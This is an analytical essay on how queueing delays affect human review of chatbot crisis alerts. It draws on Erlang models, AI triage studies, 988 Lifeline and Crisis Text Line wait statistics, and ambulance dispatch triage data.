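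Reordering the line saves time only when images are waiting. At a utilisation of 30%, the average wait in this example is only about four minutes, so even perfect software could save no more than that. A second radiologist also reduces the benefit because images wait less. This is why Thompson and colleagues found that the software helps most in busy, short-staffed clinics. The saving also depends on the threshold for flagging images. If the software flags none or all of them, it saves no time because the order stays the same. Between those extremes, the saving rises as the software catches more diseased patients, then falls as more false alarms are prioritised too.

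The same arithmetic applies to the five reviewers with 48 flags an hour. Suppose the software ranks a quarter of the flags as most urgent, and reviewers finish their current case before taking the next. The urgent cases then wait 1.4 minutes on average instead of 27, while the others wait about 36. If the ranking were right, the benefit would far outweigh the extra wait. But the software can judge a conversation's urgency only from what the user chooses to write, whereas a scan shows a blocked artery whether or not the patient mentions it. Someone who has decided to act and writes only "thanks, you've been kind" may be ranked among the less urgent cases.

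#### Dangers that no detector looks for

The 2023 model covers one disease and one detector. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends it to several diseases and detectors, using the average accuracy of FDA-cleared devices. The paper simulates a radiologist reading brain scans of patients with a blocked large artery, a bleed on the brain's surface (subdural) or a bleed around the brain (subarachnoid).

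When the simulated clinic's only detector looked for blocked arteries, patients with that condition waited less, but patients with subdural bleeds waited longer. Adding a detector for subdural bleeds fixed this and delayed the first group only slightly. The researchers then added patients with subarachnoid bleeds, which they had ranked as more urgent than subdural bleeds but for which the clinic had no detector. These patients waited behind less urgent ones, and considerably longer than they would have without any software. Some moved up the queue because the subdural detector flagged them by mistake.

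A chatbot company could easily reproduce this. If it has a good detector for suicidal statements and none for domestic violence or medical emergencies, a user who mentions a violent partner will wait behind everyone flagged as suicidal, correctly or not, if her conversation reaches the queue at all. Anyone who measured only how soon reviewers reached suicidal users would consider the system a success.

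Mastrianni and colleagues also compared ways of managing the queue. Ranking the conditions by urgency saved more time for the top condition than treating all flagged cases alike, but somewhat less for the conditions below it. Interrupting the radiologist for each urgent case saved about a quarter more time than letting the radiologist finish, but the difference disappeared in very busy clinics, where the radiologist is usually reading an urgent case already. Interrupting a crisis reviewer would carry a further risk, because the half-read conversation may also be a crisis. The researchers had no hospital data to check these results against, and most of their formulas hold only for a single radiologist.

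### Surges and long cases

The basic model assumes that flags arrive at a steady average rate, but emergency calls don't. In *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems*, Martinez Jordan and Stiber (2024) simulated the Seattle police's call system, with each incident setting off a cluster of calls from people nearby. They warn that formulas like Erlang's can require unrealistic simplifications for such a system. Chatbot users aren't gathered around one incident as these callers are, but a celebrity's suicide or the failure of a crisis line could send many of them to a chatbot in the same hour.

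Even a brief surge takes a long time to clear. Suppose that flags rise from 40 to 80 an hour for 30 minutes. Five reviewers can handle 25 of the 40 that arrive in that time, so 15 pile up. Once the rate returns to 40 an hour, the team can clear only ten of the waiting cases an hour and needs an hour and a half to catch up. Its utilisation over an eight-hour shift would average 85%, which looks comfortable despite the backlog.

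Review times matter as well as arrivals, and in particular how much they vary. For a single reviewer, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the mean wait for any distribution of review times:

$$\text{mean wait} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+v}{2}\cdot m.$$

Here $m$ is the mean review time and $v$ is the variance of review times divided by $m^2$, which measures how unpredictable they are. In the exponential case, $v = 1$ and the middle factor is 1. With the same mean, the wait would be half as long if every review took the same time, and twice as long if a few very long reviews raised $v$ to 3. The same correction holds approximately for teams of several reviewers.

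Having an AI system summarise each conversation could save reviewers time on average but still lengthen the wait for a review. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models office work in which an AI system writes a draft, a person checks it, and errors the person misses come back later as extra work. In its example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, it usually takes 30 minutes but occasionally several hours, and the average is 51 minutes. When a new task arrives every two hours, the mean wait in the model is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. When more than about three tasks arrive every four hours, the wait is shorter with AI, because people working by hand are close to overload.

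The example uses invented numbers, and crisis reviews may differ. A summary that saves the reviewer from reading an hour of chat could shorten every case by a similar amount. But if it sometimes left out that the user was quoting a lyric, or that he had pills in front of him, some cases would be reopened after a complaint or a second alarm. A company that tests such a tool should therefore record how long the longest cases take, including reopened ones, as well as the average.

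#### Reviewers who hurry

All these formulas assume that reviewers are equally careful at any load. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models when an AI system should call on people, makes the same assumption and suggests fatigue under a growing backlog as a subject for future work. If tired reviewers make more mistakes, sending them more cases lowers accuracy as well as adding delay.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that review quality can fall even without fatigue. In their model, a reviewer weighs the value of checking a draft against the delay to everything behind it. On an ordinary day in their example, the reviewer skips drafts with a perceived error risk below 11%. When risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens and this limit rises to 33%, so the reviewer skips drafts that would have been checked on an ordinary day. A crisis team could similarly lower its standard at a busy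 hour by reading only the flagged message and not the conversation around it. Its recorded review times would improve, but the resulting mistakes would appear only later, if at all.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load per reviewer. When cases exceed it, the organisation must slow the AI system down, pause its less important work, or add reviewers. Slowing or pausing the system helps only if the system creates the work. A company can pause an AI agent that submits invoices, but Daniel's crisis continues if the company pauses the chatbot, so a crisis team mostly has to add reviewers to stay within the limit.

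### People who give up, and people who come back

In asynchronous review, the user doesn't know that a queue exists. The case stays in it even if the user closes the app, so Erlang C is the natural model. In a live takeover, however, the user may see a notice that a person will join soon, and may leave before that happens. The Erlang A model accounts for this by giving each waiting person a random amount of patience, after which they leave the queue.

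An overloaded service can look healthy if it publishes only its mean wait, because users who give up shorten the queue. Suppose that 60 users an hour need a person, that five staff can handle 50, and that users are willing to wait ten minutes on average. Under Erlang C the queue would grow forever. Under Erlang A it stabilizes with a mean wait of 2.3 minutes, because 23% of users leave before anyone answers. Some of those users may have calmed down and others may have been in the greatest danger, but queue data can't be used to tell them apart.

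Many who give up will also try again. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, studied four Missouri call centres for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Applicants had to complete an interview, often by phone, and callers abandoned 54.5% of calls. Because people who needed food could not go to another provider, many called again, one of them ten times in three days. In the standard Erlang A model, people who hang up never call back, so staffing levels based on it are too low.

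At one centre with 52 staff, the researchers' model, which includes repeat calls, estimated that 194 people were needed to bring the average wait below a minute, whereas Erlang A estimated 125. Across the four centres and two performance targets, Erlang A's shortfall ranged from 0% to 85%. The 85% figure deserves little trust because it comes from a centre where Erlang A plainly did not fit. It recommended eight staff there, although waits had exceeded four minutes with over thirty. At the two centres where Erlang A reproduced the real waits tolerably well, the shortfall was below 10%. The data came from court records that did not count repeat calls, so the researchers had to assume how often people rang back. Erlang A clearly underestimates the staff needed, but the size of the error is much less certain.

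People in crisis may behave like these callers, or they may not try again. If half of the users who seek a person give up on each attempt, and 80% of those come back, users will make 1.7 attempts on average, and a team that planned for one attempt each will be overwhelmed. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can predict the effects of changes in a company, uses a simulated contact centre where people can also call again after being answered. In a crisis service, these repeat callers would include users whose first conversation did not help enough.

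In asynchronous review, a user who gets no reply may send three further alarming messages, and software that opens a case for each message will put him in the queue four times. Merging the messages into one case avoids the extra work, and the repetition may be a reason to move him up the queue.

#### Several conversations at once

Someone who answers text messages can handle several conversations at once, unlike a telephone operator. Daw, Castellanos and colleagues (2020), in *The Co-Production of Service*, analysed nearly five million messages between customers and staff of a telecommunications company. They divided each conversation into five-minute intervals and found that 57.5% of these contained no messages, because the customer had stepped away or the employee was busy with someone else. The number of open conversations is therefore a poor measure of an employee's workload.

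A company could have each member of a takeover team look after several users at once, using the silences in one conversation to reply in another. Users would wait less for a first reply, but they would also wait during the conversation while the employee wrote to somebody else. In a simulation, the researchers sent new customers to the employees whose current conversations would probably need the least attention. This cut the wait for service by over 10% and the wait during service by over 5%, without extra staff.

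Telecommunications customers can tolerate a five-minute silence. When a suicidal user goes silent, they may be looking for the right words, may have left without saying so, or may be attempting suicide. The employee can find out only by paying attention to that user, which uses up the spare time that would let them handle several conversations at once. A takeover team should therefore expect much less benefit from parallel conversations than a phone company gets.

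### What should happen when no reviewer is free

Since every finite team will sometimes be too slow, the software needs a rule for that case. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes one for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as placing orders. For each kind of action that needs a person's approval, designers must state a reversibility window, the time within which someone can undo the action without growing costs. If the expected wait from the Erlang C formula exceeds this window, escalation is too slow to count as human oversight, and the designers must hire more staff, escalate earlier, or block the action. If no one decides within the window, the system denies the action. In the main example, the software pauses a purchase of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds and rejects it if no manager has approved it by then.

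The link between staffing and oversight is the most useful part of this proposal, because it turns "a human is in the loop" into a claim that anyone with the queue data can check. But the expected wait is too lenient a test. With five reviewers and 40 flags an hour, the expected wait is 3.3 minutes, well within a ten-minute limit, yet one case in ten waits more than ten minutes. If ten minutes is the average window for a person in crisis, rather than a fixed limit for a purchase, half of all reviews finish too late. Escalating earlier is also not a simple fix, because it sends many more conversations to the same reviewers.

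Denial makes sense for a purchase, because little happens while the manager is away and the buyer can resubmit the order. A reversibility window concerns an action the AI system can delay, but a person's intervention window keeps closing during the delay. If a company had held every reply to Daniel until a reviewer approved it, he would have waited at least 18 minutes for the queue and the review. He might have taken the silence to mean that one more person didn't want to hear from him.

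*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a checkpoint without exceptions can itself become unsafe when delay is the worse mistake. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for AI agents that work with people, an agent that is unsure can send a person a question with a set of possible answers and a default. If nobody replies in time, the agent goes ahead with the default. In one example, a customer has two orders and has requested a cancellation that seems to refer to only one of them. CHAP allows a different default for each decision, whereas SARC uses the same one for all.

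The default has to be to give a person in distress some kind of answer. That answer need not wait for anyone, because there is virtually no queue for the chatbot itself, as *Customer Service Operations* (2026) observes of chatbots that handle users before human staff do. The software should still withhold particular content by default. If a user asks how many tablets are fatal, it can refuse that information at once and still respond to the person.

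Contacting somebody outside the conversation is harder, because either default can do harm. If the software does nothing when the reviewers are busy, users in danger lose their chance of help on the nights when the most people need help. If it sends every alert without a review, it also sends false alarms, which in a general chatbot may far outnumber the real crises, and some alerts will reach the person the user fears.

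## What crisis lines and message services record about response times

Every crisis line has nights when nobody is free to answer, and some lines publish how long people wait. These records matter to a chatbot company because an in-line safeguard often shows the user a crisis line's number, and the wait at that line then becomes part of response latency. The records also give an idea of what a company would face if its own staff wrote to users in distress.

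### Calls, texts and chats to the 988 Lifeline

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is an American network of over 200 independent centres that people can call, text or message through web chat. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers the 19.1 million contacts the network received from July 2022, when the 988 number took effect, to September 2025. The average wait for callers was about half a minute in every month, while the monthly average for texters ranged from under a minute to more than twelve minutes.

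| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average time to answer, by month | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |
| The same at national backup centres | 1 min 25 s to 2 min 28 s | 47 s to 21 min 24 s | 29 s to 9 min 6 s |
| Share answered, by month | 83% at the start, 90% at the end | 82% to 100% | 70% to 99% |
| Time limit before transfer to a backup centre | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
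| Average conversation, September 2025 | 14 minutes | 53 minutes | 30 minutes |

People who contact 988 first choose a service from a menu, and most then join the queue for a centre in their own state. If nobody there answers within the time limit, the system transfers them to a national backup centre. Officials told GAO that they chose the limits as a compromise. A shorter limit would get people an answer sooner, but fewer of them would reach a local counsellor, who knows the nearby clinics and can more easily arrange a visit from a mobile crisis team.

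The five-minute limit guarantees that an unanswered text is transferred, but the texter may still wait a long time for a reply. In the worst month, people whose texts went to the backup centres waited over 21 minutes on average. If the rule worked as intended, they spent at most five of those minutes in the first queue and at least 16 in the second. Backup centres help most when only one state is busy. When demand rises nationwide, every state sends them its overflow at once. Texters are more exposed to this than callers because backup centres answered 58% of all texts over the period, while local centres answered 76% of calls.

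Spanish speakers have no such backup because the national centres work only in English. Their texts stay in one queue no matter how long it gets, and in one month the average wait was 10 minutes 25 seconds. The share of Spanish chats that got an answer fell from about 99% in July 2023 to 76% in September 2025. A chatbot company that assigns reviewers by language could easily have the same weakness.

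### Why texters wait longer than callers

Officials gave GAO several reasons for the long waits. In June and July 2024, advertising campaigns and improvements to the text and chat services brought in many more people than usual. From June to September 2025, texts increased again and conversations became longer, which kept counsellors from taking the next person. At night, some states offer no local text or chat service, so their residents depend on the backup centres.

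Texts add more to the network's workload than their number suggests, because text conversations last longer than calls. In September 2025, the network received 460,264 calls and 119,747 texts. At the average lengths in the table, answering all of them would take about 107,000 hours for the calls and 106,000 for the texts. Some counsellors handle more than one text conversation at once, so the texts need less staff time than this, but the load is still comparable to that of the calls. The number of texts had more than tripled since July 2022.

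An employee who took over a live chatbot conversation would also communicate in writing. A 53-minute takeover would last as long as almost nine six-minute reviews. A company that moves reviewers from reading conversations to joining them would therefore need far more staff, or the users still in the queue would wait much longer.

In a May 2026 survey cited by Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026), 71% of leaders of 988 Lifeline centres said their centres were understaffed, and almost 90% reported difficulty getting the resources to hire.

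Crisis lines can answer texts quickly, however. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026) compares 988 with the Veterans Crisis Line, which the Department of Veterans Affairs runs with its own staff. In the year to September 2025, the veterans' line answered calls in 8.6 seconds and texts in 27.1 seconds on average, while the monthly average wait for texts to 988 varied between about one and nine minutes.

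The veterans' line had 1,149 responders in April 2026 and answered roughly 1.25 million calls, texts and chats in the year to September 2025. That is about 1,100 contacts per responder, or around five per working day. Responders have other duties, and GAO warns that the hotlines may not be directly comparable. But the figures fit the prediction from queueing theory that short waits require staff who are often free, and they suggest that keeping waits to a few seconds is expensive.

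The line's responders sometimes handle two written conversations at once, but did so for only 5% of texts and 7% of chats that year. Task & Purpose, a military news site, quotes an earlier GAO finding that the line "has not adequately assessed the risk" of such procedures.

The history of 988 also shows how much capacity matters. In December 2021, the Lifeline's ten-digit predecessor answered 24% of chats and 52% of texts, according to Good Morning America's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline expands capacity, access*. A year later, after 988 had launched and the federal government had given states money to hire and train staff, 96% of chats and 99% of texts were answered. An average wait time for the old service's chats would have covered only the minority that were answered.

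### What the official average leaves out

Timing for these averages begins once the person has selected a service and the system has routed the contact, according to *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*, a page from SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees 988. The averages therefore exclude time spent on the menu and on the survey that people fill in before a chat, which asks for their zip code and whether they are having thoughts of suicide. Timing ends when a counsellor answers, so the averages also exclude any wait for in-person help, which may be long.

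The average also leaves out people who give up, because it covers only answered contacts. The 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report June 2026* (2026) shows how many people this can exclude. Texas centres answered 19,704 of the 28,222 calls they received that month, after an average of 47 seconds. Another 3,199 calls went to the national backup, and 5,319 callers, nearly one in five, hung up first. In Mississippi, the average was 1.6 seconds and only 42 of 2,052 callers hung up.

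Abandonment is hard to interpret because people may change their minds or lose their connection. Officials in one state told GAO that a few people call hundreds of times a week and often hang up until they get a particular counsellor. Some of the Texas callers may also have phoned again and got through.

Even the answer rate can be misleading for texts. In the year to September 2025, about 10% of calls to 988 went unanswered, with an average wait of 30 seconds. Only 1% to 5% of texts went unanswered, although the average wait reached nine minutes in one month. Texters probably seem more patient because they can put the phone down and stay in the queue, whereas callers have to hold the line. If the counsellor's first message arrives after the texter has stopped looking, the service may still count the text as answered.

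A chatbot company would have the same problem when an employee takes over a live conversation. If it measures response time only until its employee writes, it will count messages to people who have already left. The time until the user replies to the employee would be a better measure.

GAO received only monthly averages, so its audit cannot show what share of texters waited more than, say, half an hour. Officials said that one contact in 100,000 had a recorded wait of over four hours, usually because of a telecommunications problem. These records are too rare to explain the long averages, because one four-hour wait among 100,000 contacts raises the average by only about a seventh of a second.

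If Daniel had called 988 when he wrote his message at 23:42, he would probably have been talking to a counsellor within a minute or two. If he had texted, which might feel more natural to someone already typing, the wait would have depended on the month and on whether his state had a text service at that hour. But these statistics cover only people who had decided to contact a person, whereas Daniel had chosen a chatbot. They don't measure how many people see a crisis line's number on the screen and never use it.

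### How Crisis Text Line moved urgent texters forward

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers answer texts from people in distress. It reported in *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017) that texters at imminent risk arrive mostly between midnight and 4 a.m. The charity counts texters as being at imminent risk if they want to die, have a plan and the means to carry it out, and intend to act within 24 hours.

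Its first program, from 2013, searched opening messages for 50 words such as "die" and "suicide" and moved any conversation containing one to the top of the queue. It therefore moved up someone who wrote "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" but not someone who wrote "I am walking towards the bridge".

The charity replaced the list with a model that learned from earlier conversations. After each one, the counsellor recorded how serious the risk had been, and the program checked which words and phrases were unusually common in the opening messages of high-risk texters. The measure it used, pointwise mutual information, compares how often a phrase $w$ appears among high-risk texters with how often it appears overall:

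$$\text{PMI}(w,\text{high risk}) = \log_2\frac{P(w\mid \text{high risk})}{P(w)}.$$

A phrase that appears in one of every 1,000 conversations overall but in eight of every 1,000 high-risk ones has a score of $\log_2 8 = 3$. A phrase that is equally common in both groups scores zero, even if it sounds alarming.

On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model produced 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and had a 13% lower miss rate. Crisis Text Line also reports 90.2% accuracy, but this figure is less informative. If one texter in 20 were at imminent risk, a program that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate. The drop in false alarms matters more, because each texter wrongly placed at the front of the queue lengthens the wait for those at imminent risk.

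#### How much shorter the waits became

Swaminathan and colleagues, who built Cerebral's detector, report that Crisis Text Line's model cut the median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3. The 75th percentile, the wait that a quarter of them exceeded, fell from 35 minutes to 11.

An undated follow-up, Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, says that with a newer model the charity could serve 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. Crisis Text Line's *Everybody Hurts* (2020) says the model achieves this 94% on average. The 94% cannot describe the same texters as the earlier figures, because if a quarter of a group wait over 11 minutes, at most three-quarters can wait under five. The service may have become faster in between or changed its definition of high risk.

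The most recent figures come from an employee who answered a question in the chat of an online meeting, recorded in Crisis Now's *988 Crisis Jam* (2023). She wrote that high-risk texters waited under one minute and the rest less than five minutes. She did not specify whether these were averages, targets or typical values.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Crisis Text Line's other texters also waited less after the change, although reordering a queue doesn't normally shorten the average wait, as the radiology example showed. Their waits probably fell because counsellors had previously read the waiting messages to judge who needed help most, and had more time to talk to people once software did the sorting.

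Crisis Text Line can also add counsellors quickly because its volunteers work from home. When an Instagram post brought record numbers of texters in December 2017, hundreds of counsellors logged in. During the 2016 election, the charity received four times its usual volume for 48 hours, but high-risk texters still waited only 39 seconds on average. The charity does not give the wait for other texters for that period.

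#### The texters whom the model misses

The newer model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk and missed about one in seven. These figures depend on what counsellors recorded after a conversation. There is no such record for people who gave up before a counsellor answered, so the charity cannot count them as misses or train the model on their words.

At the time of the follow-up, the model read only the opening messages. This suits a service that greets people by asking "What's your crisis?" but not a general chatbot. Daniel wrote about his job for an hour before he mentioned suicide, and such a model would have ranked him as low risk all evening.

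Crisis Text Line also describes a texter from that night in December 2017 who had already taken an overdose. The model moved the message to the top of the queue, and a counsellor replied within 20 seconds. Emergency services found the texter within the hour. The wait in the queue may therefore have been less than one per cent of the time it took to find the texter. Most of that time went on the conversation and the search, which ranking the queue does not shorten.

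### Where the minutes go at Cerebral

Cerebral's detector already checks messages from any point in a patient's correspondence. The model behind its keyword list is a logistic regression that scores phrases of one to five words, giving more weight to those that are frequent in the message but rare in others. It converts the result into a probability that the message describes a crisis.

In October 2022, the list removed about 90% of the 102,471 messages, which left 9,795 for the regression. The paper by Swaminathan and colleagues gives two different figures for the number of crises among the removed messages. Its review of missed crises reports four, with phrases like "tired of being alive", but one of its tables shows 28. If 28 is correct, the detector's overall sensitivity was about 93% rather than the reported 97.5%.

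The detector also did much worse in an earlier test, where it wrongly flagged 88% of 323 harmless messages, compared with 3% of the harmless messages that reached the regression in October. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of messages. To collect enough crises, they had included everything that some patients wrote in the week before a known crisis. Harmless messages from such a week are often bleak, whereas a typical message in October was about something like an appointment.

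Such a detector could raise false alarms if used on a chatbot. A person who spends an hour telling a chatbot how unhappy they are may write dozens of messages that resemble those from the earlier test. Most of the false alarms would then be about people who are suffering but in no immediate danger.

#### A fixed delay and a batch delay

The median message took 8 to 11 minutes to become an alert, and the spread of the delays helps to explain why. The detector ran every ten minutes, so the middle half of messages would wait between 2.5 and 7.5 minutes for the next run, a range of 5 minutes. Swaminathan and colleagues measured an average range of 5.1 minutes for the middle half of delays.

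This close match suggests that the schedule caused nearly all the variation, and that every message was delayed by a further three to six minutes or so, perhaps while the system copied it into a database. Running the detector every minute would have cut the median to between 3.5 and 6.5 minutes. Reducing it further would have required changes to the rest of the software. Adding specialists would have saved almost no time, since they already reviewed alerts within about a minute.

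The specialists were fast partly because they had few alerts. At the reported accuracy, the detector produced about 820 alerts in the month, or 27 a day. A general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would send its reviewers far more, and Cerebral's one-minute reviews are not evidence that those reviewers could keep up.

#### The comparison with nine hours

Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, describes the result as cutting patients' waiting times "from 10 hours to under 10 minutes". The paper puts the earlier average at over nine hours, based on an internal analysis of response times to chat messages. That analysis may have included routine questions, which staff can reasonably leave until the next day. It also measured the time until a response, while the new figure measures the time until a specialist has assessed the alert.

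There was no control group, and the company may have changed its staffing or procedures during the same period. At least some of the improvement is probably real, because before the detector, a crisis message could sit among thousands of others until someone happened to open it. A fairer estimate would compare the time from sending to first reply, for crisis messages only, before and after the change.

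### When a moderator is already in the conversation

A reviewer who is present from the start needs much less time to step in. Supportiv, an American company, runs anonymous group chats in which up to five people with similar problems talk with one another and a trained moderator. Shukla, Balaji and colleagues, who all work or have worked for Supportiv, studied 169,181 of these chats from 2024 in *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026).

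A language model reads the messages and alerts the moderator to possible suicidal thoughts. The moderator then asks, "Do you want to kill yourself right now?" If the answer is unclear, the moderator asks whether the user can commit to staying safe for the next 24 hours. Users who say yes to the first question, or who will not commit to staying safe, leave the group and see a page of links to crisis lines and emergency services.

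In cases of active suicidal intent, the moderator's first question came 71 seconds after the software's alert on average. The page of links appeared 245 seconds after the moderator's last question. These two delays add up to more than five minutes, not counting the time between the first and last questions. Moderators and other users often kept talking to the person in the meantime. Shukla and colleagues consider this useful because it let the moderator check the risk and calm the person.

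The average was 245 seconds, but the standard deviation was 557 seconds, more than twice the average, so some people must have waited much longer than others. For instance, if 95% of users saw the page after 2 minutes and 5% after 44 minutes, the average and standard deviation would be almost exactly those in the study. The real distribution is surely less extreme. A median and a 95th percentile would have been more informative.

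The measured time also ends before anyone outside the chat has acted. A user who sees the page must still choose a link, contact the service and wait for an answer, which by text can take several more minutes. Supportiv collects no names or addresses and has no record of whether users reached anyone. A referral can be recorded as taking 245 seconds even if the user closed the page and never received help.

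The delay is less serious than it looks in one respect, because the user spent those four minutes with a moderator and several other people who were paying attention to them. When the page appeared, it took the user out of that group. A crisis line may well be better equipped to help, but the transfer leaves the person alone for a time. A chatbot that ends a conversation and displays a phone number does the same. It could instead show the number at once and keep talking until the user says that someone has answered.

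The arrangement resembles a live takeover by an employee who has followed the conversation from the beginning and so has no history to read. It needs a moderator for every small group, though, and nobody could supply that many for the users of a general chatbot. Measured against the moderators' judgement, the software's positive predictive value was 46%, so more than half of its alerts were false alarms. Its sensitivity was 87.5%, so it missed about one in eight of the cases the moderators identified.

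### Whether faster answers lead to better outcomes

These services record how long people waited, but they have not published figures that link the wait to what happened to them afterwards. Swaminathan and colleagues write that prompt contact can divert people from a suicide attempt, but they did not test this at Cerebral and leave the effect on hospital visits to future research. Shukla and colleagues measured how users' emotions changed during a chat, but excluded users with active suicidal intent because those users left for crisis services. The texter found by emergency services within an hour is a single case, and nobody can know what would have happened after a slower reply.

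The clearest benefit of shorter waits in the records is that more people reach a counsellor. When waits for 988's texts and chats rose in the summer of 2024, counsellors answered a smaller share of contacts. A surge in demand caused both changes, so this does not prove that longer waits drove people away, though that is the natural explanation.

The case for speed therefore rests mainly on evidence about how quickly crises unfold. That evidence gives only an upper limit on the benefit, because a timely answer may still fail to help. It also cannot show whether cutting a wait from three minutes to one saves as many people as cutting it from thirty minutes to ten.

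Simply comparing people who waited a short time with people who waited longer would be misleading. Suppose a service answers its high-risk texters after one minute and the others after five, and 4% of the first group and 1% of the second later attempt suicide. Fast answers would appear to quadruple the risk, when the service answered those texters faster because they were in more danger.

A surge in messages allows a better comparison because it lengthens the wait for reasons that have little to do with any one person. Researchers could compare texters who sent similar opening messages just before and during the surge, and check hospital and death records for both groups. If an advertising campaign caused the surge, it may also have changed who gets in touch, which would weaken the comparison.

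Random assignment could show more firmly whether a longer wait makes a difference. When two texters with the same predicted risk are waiting and only one counsellor is free, one of them has to go second. A service could choose the order at random and, after enough cases, compare the outcomes of those who went first with those who went second.

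## What emergency dispatch shows about triage and acting on alerts

Ambulance dispatchers also have to judge danger from a stranger's words, and two randomised trials have tested software to help them do it. Both trials measured what people did with the software's advice, and human review of a chatbot also depends on that step.

### How dispatchers divide calls by urgency

The first standard in dispatch is for how quickly centres answer the phone. The American National Emergency Number Association (NENA) requires centres to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and recommends 95% within 20, according to Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*. In England, NHS England's *2026/27 ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2025) sets an average answer time of 10 seconds.

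These exact numbers are conventions. NFPA Journal (2023), the magazine of an American fire safety association that has its own call-handling standard, reports that few centres seem able to meet that standard and that no scientific evidence shows its specific times are vital. Answering quickly also takes many staff. LAPD (2026), a staffing document from the Los Angeles police, uses an Erlang calculator to estimate that the department needs 100 operators per 24 hours to meet the 15-second standard at 332 emergency calls an hour. In 2024, the department answered 2.4 million of the 2.9 million 911 calls it received.

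Emergency call handlers in England ask a few mandatory pre-triage questions before the full assessment, to find life-threatening cases as early as possible. For these cases, the service sends an ambulance immediately, diverting one from a less urgent call if necessary. While the ambulance travels, the call handler tells bystanders how to give basic life support and where to fetch a defibrillator. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar order in the standard American training, where dispatch is the third of six phases and comes before updates to the crew and instructions to the caller. Dispatching early avoids losing minutes to further questions, and the dispatcher can still redirect the ambulance after learning more.

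For many less urgent calls, the service instead holds the ambulance back while a clinician reviews the case by phone, and the clinician may refer the patient elsewhere. The table gives the official targets for each category and the average times for July 2026 from NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026).

| Category | Target average | Target for 90% of cases | Actual average, July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
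| 1: Life-threatening | 7 min | 15 min | 8 min |
| 2: Emergency | 18 min | 40 min | 29 min 49 s |
| 3: Urgent | none | 2 h | 1 h 51 min |
| 4: Less urgent | none | 3 h | 2 h 25 min |

Category 2 ambulance calls include suspected heart attacks and strokes. HSJ's *Trusts expect to miss emergency care target* reports that the government's interim response target for these calls is 25 minutes in 2026–27, and that four of England's ten ambulance trusts expect to miss even that.

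These times run from the emergency call until a vehicle reaches the patient, so unlike the 988 Lifeline's averages, they cover almost the whole response latency.

### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage means giving an urgent case too low a priority, and overtriage means giving a less urgent case too high a priority. In *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*, Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues (2025) compared the priority of 96,099 dispatches in a region of Quebec with the paramedics' judgement on the scene. They reported overtriage of 75.7% and undertriage of 5.4%.

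Overtriage can mean either the share of urgent dispatches that turn out not to be urgent or the share of non-urgent patients who get an urgent dispatch. Undertriage can likewise mean either the share of low-priority dispatches that turn out to be urgent or the share of urgent patients who get a low-priority dispatch. The Quebec paper's methods section defines both rates as shares of patients, but its published percentages are shares of dispatches. Calculated from the paper's counts, the two versions are nearly equal across all calls but can differ greatly for a single type of complaint.

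| | All calls | Psychiatric | Overdose or poisoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Urgent dispatches | 75,889 | 2,429 | 2,108 |
| Share of these that were not urgent on the scene | 76% | 92% | 69% |
| Low-priority dispatches | 20,210 | 1,012 | 18 |
| Share of these that were urgent on the scene | 5% | 3% | 11% |
| Share of all urgent patients who got low priority | 6% | 13% | 0.3% |

Dispatchers gave high priority to nearly every patient with an urgent overdose, but low priority to about one in eight urgent psychiatric patients. When undertriage is measured as a share of low-priority dispatches instead, overdoses have one of the worst rates in the study and psychiatric calls one of the better ones, although the overdose rate is based on two of only 18 patients. A chatbot company that reports the share of "missed crises" should therefore state the denominator.

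The 92% for psychiatric calls also needs careful interpretation, because paramedics classified patients as urgent if they had symptoms such as low blood pressure, breathing trouble, chest pain or confusion, and as stable otherwise. A man with a normal pulse who intended to kill himself that night could count as stable, and sending him an ambulance quickly would then count as overtriage.

Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, object that the study treats three different priority levels as equally urgent. They work for the organisation that maintains the dispatch system, so they have an interest in its reputation, but the data partly support them. Paramedics found 51% of patients stable at the highest level, 67.5% at the next and 86% at the lowest of the three. Without the lowest level, overtriage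 drops to 66%, which is still high. Scott and colleagues also argue that a patient who proves stable when examined may still have seemed at risk over the phone. Similarly, a reviewer who calls for help after reading a convincing threat that turns out to be a quotation may have made the right decision given what she could read.

Overtriage rates elsewhere vary widely. *A classification model for the telephonic triage of low acuity abdominal complaints*, a South African paper from 2026, cites earlier studies with rates from 23.4% to 78%. In *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* (2025), dispatchers gave high priority to 85% of severely injured patients, but also to 89% of those without severe injuries.

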